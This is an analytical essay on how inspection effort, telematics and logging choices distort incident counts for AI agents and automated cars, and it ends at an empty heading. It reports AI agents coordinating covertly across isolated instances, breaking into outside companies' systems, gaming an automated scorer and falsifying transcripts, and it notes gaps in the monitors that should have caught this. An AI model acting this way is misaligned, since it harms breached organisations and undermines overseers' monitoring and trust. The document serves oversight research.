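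A model released next year will therefore face tests that no model faced in 2025, and may fail them in ways that nobody could have recorded then. But there is still no test for a kind of failure that nobody has noticed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one way OpenAI looks for such failures, in which a reasoning model studies how users respond in real conversations and works out what went wrong. This search does not depend on earlier incident records, but it can find only failures that users react to.

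Journalists have clearly brought incidents into the public record, but there is less evidence that they direct inspection. In August 2026, after a report by the news site The Information, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in an outside system during testing (Fortune, 2026). Google knew in July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems, and disclosed this in September after the Wall Street Journal got in touch (Willison, 2026). Google said the cases did not warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped once it determined that the companies were real. The newspaper's inquiry added three incidents to the public count without anyone inspecting Gemini again.

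### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence that one incident leads inspectors to others comes from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how to trick the automated scorer.

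OpenAI had a warning on record before the attack, but the warning did not lead to enough inspection to prevent the attack. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 that staff traced to agents using a message board to move around the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the policing simulations, every recorded crime affects the next patrol, whereas a company's incident record affects the next inspection only if somebody takes it seriously.

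OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, and a series of other disclosures followed.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | New incidents | What prompted the search or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Anthropic | 3 | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| August 6 | Meta | 1 | A news report |
| After August | Anthropic | 1 | Preparing transcripts for METR |
| September 16 | OpenAI | 6 | A new disclosure process |
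| Mid-September | Google | 3 | A newspaper's inquiry |
| October 16 | OpenAI | 4 | Not clear |

Only Anthropic's first search shows the whole sequence, in which one incident record prompts a search that produces more. Anthropic began the search on July 23 because of OpenAI's disclosure, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in stored transcripts for about three months. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might have gone unrecorded for much longer.

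The fourth incident came to light through preparations for METR's outside review, which was a response to the first three, so the loop ran a second time. Anthropic's later, much larger search found nothing else as serious, and the sequence stopped there.

The other rows are weaker evidence. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) links OpenAI's September disclosures to a new process for reporting safety issues internally, so some of the increase may reflect a change in what the company reported rather than in where it looked. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the October cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. It is unclear whether earlier incidents led staff to these two.

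Anthropic's search also differed from a police patrol in that the record concerned OpenAI but the inspection took place at Anthropic. In this case the record directed attention to a kind of failure rather than to the company that already had a bad record, which spread inspection more evenly across companies. But even Anthropic's largest search was narrow, because it started from signs of internet access. It could easily have missed a model that gave dangerous medical advice or lied about its work.

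### The investigators' scope and California's lawsuit

Other responses did concentrate on OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, where they got more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Nearly all the data they analyzed came from July 7 to 13, the week of the attack. According to Redwood Research, the agreed scope left out the agents' use of such message boards during training, which dated back to May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13.

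Such an investigation adds a lot of detail about an already known incident. For example, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Nobody has published a comparable check of another week at OpenAI or of another developer's agents, so we can't tell whether 7% is unusual.

On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI had disclosed ten additional incidents in September and October. It is not clear what the 80 are. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz 2026) describes them as more than 80 escapes from containment, while *California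 Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills 2026) describes them as at least 80 undisclosed losses of control. These could be different things, since an agent can ignore its instructions without leaving its test environment.

OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026). Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google support the claim that other labs have identified the problem too. But California had good reason to start with OpenAI, because hundreds of agents jointly attacking a company for days is far more serious than the three intrusions Google described, which the model ended itself. Later comparisons of companies by their recorded incidents could still mislead an analyst. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that may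 reveal further incidents, while competitors that nobody has sued will not have to produce theirs.

Inspection of OpenAI is also growing for other reasons. Mills reports that on the day the lawsuit was filed, the company announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. The announcement came too soon to be a considered response to the suit, but it followed four months of bad news about the company's tests.

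### What later counts will show

OpenAI now looks much harder for misbehavior than it did before the attack. It paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its defenses, partly by expanding its monitoring. A review METR published in October found gaps in the monitoring system OpenAI was using in July. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, also from October, OpenAI stated that it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

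The effect on later counts could be large. The figures below are invented because OpenAI has not published the ones needed for a real calculation.

| | Partial monitoring | Full monitoring, same behavior | Full monitoring, half as many incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs with an incident | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Share of runs monitored | 25% | 100% | 100% |
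| Share of incidents caught in monitored runs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded incidents | 25 | 100 | 50 |

In this example, the change in monitoring alone quadruples the count if the models stay the same, and the count still doubles if they become twice as safe. Comparing two periods of full monitoring, or comparing models on the same tasks, would therefore be a better way to tell whether OpenAI's agents are improving.

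OpenAI made a comparison of the second kind in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. Because both models faced the same tasks, a change in how many tasks the company monitors cannot explain the difference. But one model may be better at recognizing a simulation or avoiding flags.

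The apparent trend also depends on which date an analyst uses. Break-ins surged between July and October 2026 when counted by date of disclosure, but by date of occurrence Anthropic's cases go back to January, and each search of old transcripts makes the first half of the year look worse. Neither count shows the trend reliably, because nobody searched the transcripts of 2025 and 2026 equally thoroughly. Duplicate entries exaggerate the surge further. On August 6 the OECD's monitor added both *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), which appear to describe the same event.

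### Blood clots and software flaws

How much such a loop can distort incident records depends on how strongly inspection affects them. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, but researchers have measured it for blood clots after surgery. Clots in the legs or lungs often cause no clear symptoms, so a hospital that orders more scans finds more of them. In *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure*, Bilimoria and colleagues (2013) studied Medicare records of about 955,000 surgical patients at 2,786 US hospitals and divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned for clots.

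| Per 1,000 patients | Hospitals that scanned least | Hospitals that scanned most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 32 | 167 | 5.2 |
| Recorded clots, adjusted for patients' risk | 5.0 | 13.5 | 2.7 |

Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality also recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 patients, compared with 4.8 at hospitals with the fewest), even though they gave preventive treatment slightly more often. A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate could easily have chosen one that rarely looked for clots.

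These numbers allow a rough calculation of what would happen if AI audits followed records. Among the hospitals, recorded clots rose roughly as the number of scans to the power of 0.6. Let r be the ratio of incidents that two AI systems would have on record if auditors inspected them equally, and P the ratio of inspections they end up with. If inspections follow records exactly, and AI records respond to inspection as the clot records did, then

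P = r × P^0.6, which gives P = r^2.5

A system with twice the incidents of another would end up with nearly six times the inspections. For crime reports, the same calculation gave a ratio of 2.3. The feedback loop is much stronger here, but it still settles, and two equally risky systems would end up with equal inspection. It would run away only if doubling the inspections at least doubled the records (an exponent of 1 or more).

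The exponent of 0.6 probably overstates the effect of scanning alone, because doctors also order more scans when more of their patients seem to have clots. Adjusting for patients' risk only partly corrects for this. The exponent also comes from comparing hospitals at one time, and from scans rather than AI audits. But an exponent below 1 is plausible for AI as well, since auditors tend to find the obvious failures first. Anthropic's largest search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as its first one and ended with only one additional serious incident on record.

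Software flaws are a closer comparison, because security researchers choose what to examine much as AI auditors do. Christey and Martin, who worked on two of the largest public catalogs of such flaws, argued in *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) that the counts depend heavily on which products and types of flaw researchers look at. In 2014, a project at CERT/CC, a US security center, used one tool to test Android apps automatically for a single mistake, a failure to check security certificates properly, and added more than a thousand entries. That project accounted for much of the 2014 spike in the US National Vulnerability Database, which grew by about 5,200 entries in 2013, 7,900 in 2014 and 6,500 in 2015.

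A record can also attract researchers to a product. In December 2021 a severe flaw became public in Log4j, free software that many other programs use to keep logs. Researchers promptly examined it more closely, and its maintainers disclosed three more flaws in the same version before the end of the month. These flaws were already in the software and the maintainers were now fixing them, but to anyone counting flaws per product, Log4j would have seemed to have suddenly become much worse.

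### Reports from outside

In the model of police patrols, the feedback loop did not run away when residents' reports made up 18% of new records. At least as large a share of AI incident data seems to come from outside reports. Field events make up 41% of the Agent Incident Registry, and half of the AI Incident Database's matches for chatbots and self-harm in 2025 were individual cases. The comparison is loose, since companies found some of the field events through their own monitoring, and press interest affects which victims' cases get reported.

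Hugging Face is an example of an outsider reporting an incident. According to KQED, it detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests. Outsiders do not always notice, as Anthropic's cases show. They are least likely to notice failures in training and internal testing, where there may be no customers or victims. A feedback loop could therefore be stronger there than in the public databases.

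### Repair and replacement

In the urn model, police patrols never change the crime rate, but developers often fix what auditors find. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reinforcing feedback loops, which push a system further in one direction, from balancing ones, which hold it steady. When developers fix the failures an audit finds, they add a balancing loop, because the next audit has fewer failures left to find.

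The face analysis audits show how strong this effect can be. *Gender Shades* tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. About a year after those measurements, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on newer versions and added two companies that the first audit had left out. The table gives the software's error rates in classifying the gender of darker-skinned women.

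| Company | First audit | Re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not audited | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not audited | 22.5% |

By the time of the re-audit, the three companies with a bad record all had lower error rates than the two with no record. An auditor who retested only those three would have missed the products with the highest error rates. Raji and Buolamwini avoided that mistake by also testing companies with no record. However, the three companies knew the test, so their products may have improved more on it than in ordinary use.

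When inspectors choose workplaces with bad records, it is hard to tell whether later improvement comes from the inspection or from chance. A workplace that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next year whether or not an inspector comes. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces in high-hazard industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency did not inspect. Injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The data came from workers' compensation claims, so they did not depend on what inspectors recorded.

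A 9.4% reduction would offset little of a fivefold difference in inspection. AI developers can often achieve a larger reduction, because one correction to a model reaches all its users at once, whereas every factory has to fix its own machines. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its most worrying break-in, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement in the underlying reasoning, but it found no single root cause. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

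Fixing flaws slows the feedback loop only if auditors notice the fixes. Suppose two AI systems each have 100 flaws, each audit finds a fifth of the flaws remaining in a system, and the developer fixes everything found. If the auditor starts with system A and keeps returning because of its record, four audits find 20, 16, 13 and 10 flaws. A now has 59 flaws on record and 41 left, while B has none on record and 100 left. An auditor who goes by the total on record will return to A, but one who notices that each audit finds fewer flaws may try B. Incident databases make it easy to rely on the total, because they keep old entries and rarely record whether the developer has fixed the problem.

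A runaway loop also needs many rounds of inspection, and models are replaced quickly. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems in the spring or early summer of 2026, and by September Anthropic was testing its successor. According to Janson's growth law for the urn model, even if one system fails twice as often as another, the safer one's share of inspections halves only when the number of rounds quadruples. An auditor who picks a target every week for six months makes 26 choices, enough for that share to halve about twice. The safer system would get too little attention, but auditors would still inspect it sometimes until both systems were obsolete.

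However, although a new Claude or GPT model starts with no incidents of its own, its developer keeps the same name, reputation and regulators. Anthropic and OpenAI also both turned old failures into tests for later models. In practice, auditors may choose between companies or kinds of failure rather than between models, and companies and kinds of failure last much longer than models do.

### A runaway loop or a lasting skew?

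Incident records guide some AI inspections, and inspections certainly produce new records. Few analysts correct for inspection effort, so AI auditing also meets that condition for a runaway loop. The other two conditions mostly fail, because many reports come from outside these inspections and developers repair much of what auditors find. The most likely result is a lasting skew, in which some companies and failures get several times more attention than their risk justifies, while the others still get some.

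A runaway loop also requires inspection to be scarce. The officer in the urn model can visit only one area a day, whereas software can read every transcript. If OpenAI monitors all the relevant training runs, old records no longer affect which of those runs it monitors, and the loop within that part of the company largely ends. The gap in recorded incidents between companies may widen, however, because a developer that monitors a tenth of its runs will have far fewer incidents on record than OpenAI. That gap would last as long as the difference in monitoring, even if no record ever influenced another inspection.

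The risk of a near-runaway feedback loop is greatest for failures that victims cannot see. If a credit-scoring model wrongly rejects people in certain postcodes, each applicant sees only one rejection and has no reason to suspect a pattern. The failure goes unreported, so a designer who writes tests from past incidents has no record of it to start from, just as a color with no balls in the urn can never be drawn. Inspecting the failures already on file more thoroughly would not create that record.

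## What does crash reporting show when the manufacturer keeps the log?

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving under its Standing General Order. Almost no other kind of AI incident has been subject to mandatory reporting for as long. Targeted audits play little part in these data because inspectors don't choose which cars to watch. A crash gets into the data if the manufacturer learns of it, which depends largely on what the car records and sends to the manufacturer.

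### Who must report what

The order covers two kinds of system. "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving themselves. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a report only if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash meets one of these criteria:

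| | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving systems |
|---|---|---|
| Report due within five days | Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | The same, plus any crash after which a vehicle had to be towed |
| Report due the following month | None | Damage likely to exceed $1,000, or any damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

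These criteria date from June 2025. Before then, companies also had to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed, and all crashes of automated driving systems, however minor. Anyone comparing reports from 2024 and 2026 therefore has to account for the rule change as well as any change in safety. The order names 106 companies. In May 2026, NHTSA applied to renew it for three years without further changes, according to *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). NHTSA also plans to make it a permanent regulation.

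The deadline runs from the day a company has "notice" of a crash. Notice can come from any source, including a lawsuit, a news story or a customer's phone call, and the company has to report even if it hasn't verified the facts. But the order doesn't require a company to look for crashes.

It still gives the agency much more information than it had before. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) describes the older system, in which manufacturers filed reports quarterly, could leave out a death unless someone alleged a defect, and did not identify which cars had automation.

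### Why the counts cannot rank manufacturers

NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), the first release of Level 2 data, covered 392 crashes reported by 12 companies up to May 15, 2022.

| Company | Level 2 crashes reported |
|---|---|
| Tesla | 273 |
| Honda | 90 |
| Subaru | 10 |
| Nine others combined | 19 |

When NHTSA published the figures, including Tesla's 70% share, it warned that they could not be used to compare the safety of manufacturers. The counts are not adjusted for the number of vehicles or the miles they drove, because manufacturers hold that information and don't have to report it. In 2026 the agency turned down requests to add mileage. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation.

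The other problem is that manufacturers differ widely in what their cars record and send back to them over a wireless link, called telematics. Telematics was the most frequently cited source of the reports in 2022. A company with good telematics can learn of a crash almost immediately, while another may hear of it only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the driver assistance was on.

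Even when a manufacturer knew of a Level 2 crash, it often knew little about it. Only 98 of the 392 crash reports included information about injuries. Robotaxi operators, whose vehicles carry many cameras and sensors, knew more. They and other developers of automated driving systems had reported 130 crashes by then, and listed 108 of them as causing no injuries.

The gap between manufacturers has since grown. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, reviewed the Level 2 data up to December 2025. It found that Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. No other carmaker had reported more than 99, and nine had reported fewer than ten each. Telematics was the source of 83% of Tesla's reports.

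Based on these percentages, removing the reports that came from telematics would leave Tesla with about 420 and all other carmakers together with about 320, so Tesla's share would fall from 85% to about 57%. This rough correction is probably somewhat off, since owners would have told manufacturers about some of those crashes anyway. But it suggests that much of Tesla's lead comes from the company knowing about more of its crashes. The rest of the lead could reflect more driving with the system on, more crashes per mile, or both.

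Ford submitted 35 reports over the same period, and Tesla submitted about 70 times as many. The ratio of actual crashes could be much smaller if Tesla learns of a larger share of its crashes than Ford does. For example, if Tesla learned of 90% of its reportable crashes and Ford of 10% (both percentages are invented), Tesla would have had about 2,710 crashes and Ford 350, a ratio of less than eight, before any adjustment for miles driven.

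More recent figures don't adjust for mileage either. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, puts Tesla's total at nearly 4,000 crashes and finds that the monthly count keeps reaching new records, even though the 2025 rules cover fewer kinds of crash. Lambert, who writes for the electric-vehicle site Electrek, believes that Tesla drivers cover more miles with driver assistance than other manufacturers' drivers do, so having more crashes isn't necessarily a problem.

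The reports also help NHTSA decide where to look next, and the agency says that Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations. A manufacturer with good telematics therefore supplies more of the evidence that can lead to an investigation of its own cars than one that seldom learns of crashes. This is one part of the feedback loop, although NHTSA also checks police reports, news stories and owners' complaints, which do not depend on telematics.

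### Two crashes that Ford did not know about

On February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 miles per hour and killed its driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E in the same mode hit stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed two people. In both crashes, the recorders showed no braking by the Mach-E or its driver before impact.

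Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month afterwards, when NTSB investigators asked it for details. Ford then reported both crashes to NHTSA, as the order requires.

The cars had telematics, but Ford used them to evaluate BlueCruise internally and had not designed them to detect reportable crashes, so they did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. In San Antonio, the data Ford received on BlueCruise stopped five and a half minutes before the crash. In Philadelphia, the car's emergency system called 911, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on.

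The recorders inside the cars had gaps too. The main BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car did not record the crash, and investigators could not find out why. The one in the Philadelphia car kept only the last two seconds before impact. Other modules supplied some of the missing information, including where each driver was looking, but the NTSB needed Ford's help to read the data. Without that help, neither the board nor the police could have determined that BlueCruise was in use.

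Of Ford's 35 other reports, 16 came from drivers or their representatives, 11 have an unknown source, and only two list telematics as a source. One of those two concerned a test of a system still in development, and the driver reported the crash in the other, according to its description.

The NTSB concludes that NHTSA's data probably do not reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes. It notes that more than half of new 2023 cars from a group of major manufacturers, excluding Tesla, could steer themselves within a lane and control their speed. The board can't say how many crashes are missing, and two cases at one company aren't enough to estimate the number. But these were fatal crashes that drew police and federal investigators, and Ford would presumably be even less likely to hear about a crash in which an airbag went off and no one was seriously hurt.

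The board recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organization, proposed changing the order so that a company able to receive data from its cars would have to identify and report crashes. At present, a company that collects less crash data has less to report, which could give it a reason to collect less. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, replying that it covers information from any source, not only telematics. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, because Ford had no information from any source until somebody posted on a forum.

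### Late, redacted and false reports

A manufacturer with good telematics can still report crashes late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Late reports can make crashes seem to fall when they haven't. If a company has 100 crashes every month but reports 30 of them four months late, the latest months will always seem to have 30% fewer crashes than earlier ones, and each month's apparent drop will disappear as its missing reports arrive.

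Tesla also withholds most of what would explain its crashes. Companies may claim that three parts of a report are confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating under the conditions its system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Lambert found that Tesla had redacted the written account in 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted almost none. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a redaction mark means that the company has claimed confidentiality, not that the agency has accepted the claim.

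Redaction stops outside researchers from working out what went wrong, though NHTSA can still read the full text and the number of crashes doesn't change. Lambert's team tries to get around this by matching the unredacted city, vehicle, speed and time with local news of fatal accidents, which works only for crashes that made the news.

The clearest case of false reporting involved Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. A driverless Cruise car then struck her, stopped, and moved again, dragging her 20 feet. Cruise filed an initial report, which was then due within one day, and another on October 11. NHTSA found that neither mentioned the dragging, which first appeared in an updated report on November 3.

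The agency discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise (SFist, 2024). Cruise maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter, but agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty. In November 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024).

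The false report didn't change a simple count of crashes, because Cruise had reported a crash from the start, but it made the crash look much less serious than it was. It was discovered only because the car had recorded video. If Cruise had kept no video, the agency would have had to rely on witnesses, and a false account might have gone uncorrected for longer.

These failures affect the data differently and call for different remedies:

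| Failure | Example | Effect on the data | What could reveal the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car does not record the event | The main BlueCruise module in San Antonio | The crash may be missing, or its cause unclear | Other recorders and witnesses |
| The car records but does not transmit | Ford's telematics left out airbag deployment | The crash is missing until somebody tells the manufacturer | The data still in the car |
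| The company reports late or redacts | Tesla | Recent months look too safe, or the public can't see the cause | Waiting for late reports; the full text held by NHTSA |
| The company reports falsely | Cruise | The crash is counted but looks less serious | Video or other original data |

NHTSA can punish a company for misreporting a crash the company knows about, but it has much less power over a company that never learns of the crash. Yet crashes missing from the data probably distort comparisons between manufacturers far more than false reports do. The agency has declined to require reports to be independently verified, because that would delay them and add to companies' work. It says it investigates further where appropriate, as it did with Cruise.

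### Crashes that human drivers never report

A similar difference in logging affects comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers. A robotaxi operator knows about nearly every scrape, but two drivers who bump cars in a parking lot may exchange phone numbers and leave without calling the police. Comparing an operator's full log with police records therefore makes driverless cars look worse than they are.

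Researchers usually correct for this as in the Bogotá crime simulation, by dividing the police figure by the share of cases reported:

estimated human crash rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − share of crashes not reported)

*The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (Blincoe et al., 2023), a study for NHTSA, estimated that about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries are missing from police records. Correcting for these missing crashes multiplies the crash rate for human drivers by 2.5 for property damage and by about 1.5 for injuries.

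*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2024), written mostly by employees of Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, compares the company's driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. The Waymo crash data come from the company's reports under the Standing General Order. Waymo's cars had about 0.56 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, while the human rate, corrected for unreported crashes, was 2.80. The table shows how the difference changes if the share of unreported crashes is higher or lower.

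| Injury crashes not reported to police | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 71% |
| 32% (the estimate used) | 2.80 | 80% |
| 50% | 3.81 | 85% |

Waymo has an advantage even before the correction, which increases it. Chance is a larger source of uncertainty, since 0.56 per million miles amounts to only about four crashes.

For crashes with minor damage, the correction for unreported human crashes can determine whether driverless cars have a higher or lower crash rate than human drivers. Suppose that police record two property-damage crashes per million miles of human driving and a driverless fleet reports four (invented figures). Before any correction, the driverless rate is twice the human rate. If 60% of human crashes go unreported, the human rate is five, and the driverless rate is 20% lower. If only 40% go unreported, the human rate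 is 3.3, and the driverless rate is 20% higher.

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by counting only police-reported crashes for both automated and human drivers. By that measure, Kusano and colleagues found 2.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 55% fewer than the 4.68 for human drivers. The two counts are still not perfectly matched, because a company that answers to a regulator may call the police about a dent that two drivers would settle privately.

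## How do audits change what developers log?

An AI developer keeps most of the records that its auditors read, whereas a neighborhood doesn't keep the records that police use to decide where to patrol. The developer's staff decide what to log, how long to keep the logs, which events count as incidents and how hard to search for them. Carmakers make similar decisions, and Ford's decisions left it unaware of two fatal crashes until outsiders mentioned them.

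The comparison with policing fails most clearly in record-keeping. A patrol changes the records by discovering crimes, but an audit can also change how a developer keeps its records. A developer that expects auditors to read its logs might keep fewer of them, or it might keep better ones to answer the auditors' questions. These responses bias risk estimates in opposite directions.

### Equal incidents, unequal logs

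Suppose that developers A and B have 10 incidents each, and that auditors examine 90% of A's activity but only 10% of B's. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If auditors recognize every incident that left a usable trace, then

expected records = incidents × inspection rate × logging rate

An analyst who knows the inspection rates can correct for unequal inspection by dividing each developer's number of records by that developer's rate. The table shows the result when inspection leaves logging unchanged, reduces it or increases it.

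| Logging rate | A's records | B's records | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 − 0.8 × inspection rate | 2.52 | 0.92 | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 + 0.5 × inspection rate | 8.55 | 0.55 | 9.5 | 5.5 |

Dividing by the inspection rate leaves incidents × logging rate, so the comparison is fair only if the two developers log equally well. If both log everything, this correction restores the true figures. If logging falls as inspection rises, A keeps traces of only 28% of its incidents and B of 92%, so B looks over three times as dangerous as A. If inspection improves logging, A looks 1.7 times as dangerous as B.

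The correction can even increase the error. When logging falls, A has 2.7 times as many records as B before correction, which overstates A's danger relative to B. Correcting the records overstates B's relative danger by slightly more.

More inspection can also produce fewer records. With a logging rate that falls as inspection rises, a developer's expected records are 10 × q × (1 − 0.8q), where q is the inspection rate. Expected records peak at about 3.1 when auditors examine 62.5% of the developer's activity, and drop to 2 when they examine all of it. This does not happen in the urn model of policing, because an extra patrol never removes a ball.

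If a developer logged less under inspection, this would also weaken the feedback loop, because auditors would respond to its shrinking records by inspecting other developers. From outside, logging less would look the same as fixing failures, since both reduce the incident count, but it would not make users safer.

### Reporting an incident and looking for one

Two economists at Harvard Law School, Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when it pays to confess. In their model, someone who has caused harm reports it only if

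r ≤ p × s

where r is the penalty for those who report, s is the penalty for those the authorities catch, and p is the chance of getting caught. If the penalty after getting caught is $1 million and the chance is 20%, it pays to report as long as reporting costs no more than $200,000. A regulator that sets r at exactly p × s deters as much harm as before, and saves money because it no longer has to investigate the people who confess.

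Logs affect this decision because they affect p, the chance of getting caught. If keeping fewer logs cuts p from 20% to 5%, the developer will report an incident only if doing so costs $50,000 or less. A decision about log storage, perhaps made long before any incident, can therefore determine whether the developer reports one.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that people know what harm they have caused. Developers often don't, as Anthropic's search of its old transcripts showed. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000) studies companies that must investigate to find out what they are doing wrong. In its example, Coors reviewed its Colorado brewery at some expense and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations the state would never otherwise have known about.

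In their model, investigating lets a company fix a problem but also makes the regulator more likely to find it, for example because an employee leaks the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is causing harm worth 100. Investigating costs 10 and fixing the problem costs 40, so society would gain 50 if the company did both. The regulator will find the problem 80% of the time if the company has investigated and 20% if it hasn't.

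Suppose a company causes harm of 100, and its chance of being fined is 80% if it has investigated and 20% if it never investigates. The regulator sets the fine at 125 so that a company that has investigated pays 100 on average, which covers the full harm. A company that never investigates then expects to pay only 25.

| | Cost of investigating and fixing | Expected cost of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
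| Fine of 125 in every case | 50 | 25 |
| Fine of 500 for a company that has not investigated | 50 | 100 |

With a single fine, the company is better off not investigating. But raising the fine to 500 for everyone would lead a company that had investigated to spend up to 400 to prevent harm worth only 100. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose charging the higher fine only to companies that did not investigate. They admit that a regulator can rarely observe how hard a company looked, and suggest using indirect signs, such as whether the company disclosed the problem or fixed it. A regulator may be able to do better with AI developers by testing their monitoring directly, as METR did at OpenAI.

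Liability gives AI companies another reason not to look for harm. McGregor (2026) points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a written record of harm can end up in court, because the parties to a US lawsuit can demand each other's documents. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar suits were pending.

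Many companies still collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". Companies can use these to improve a product without having to write the word "harm". McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. That could make the products safer, but outsiders who count incidents wouldn't see any of this work.

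### Violations that companies report themselves

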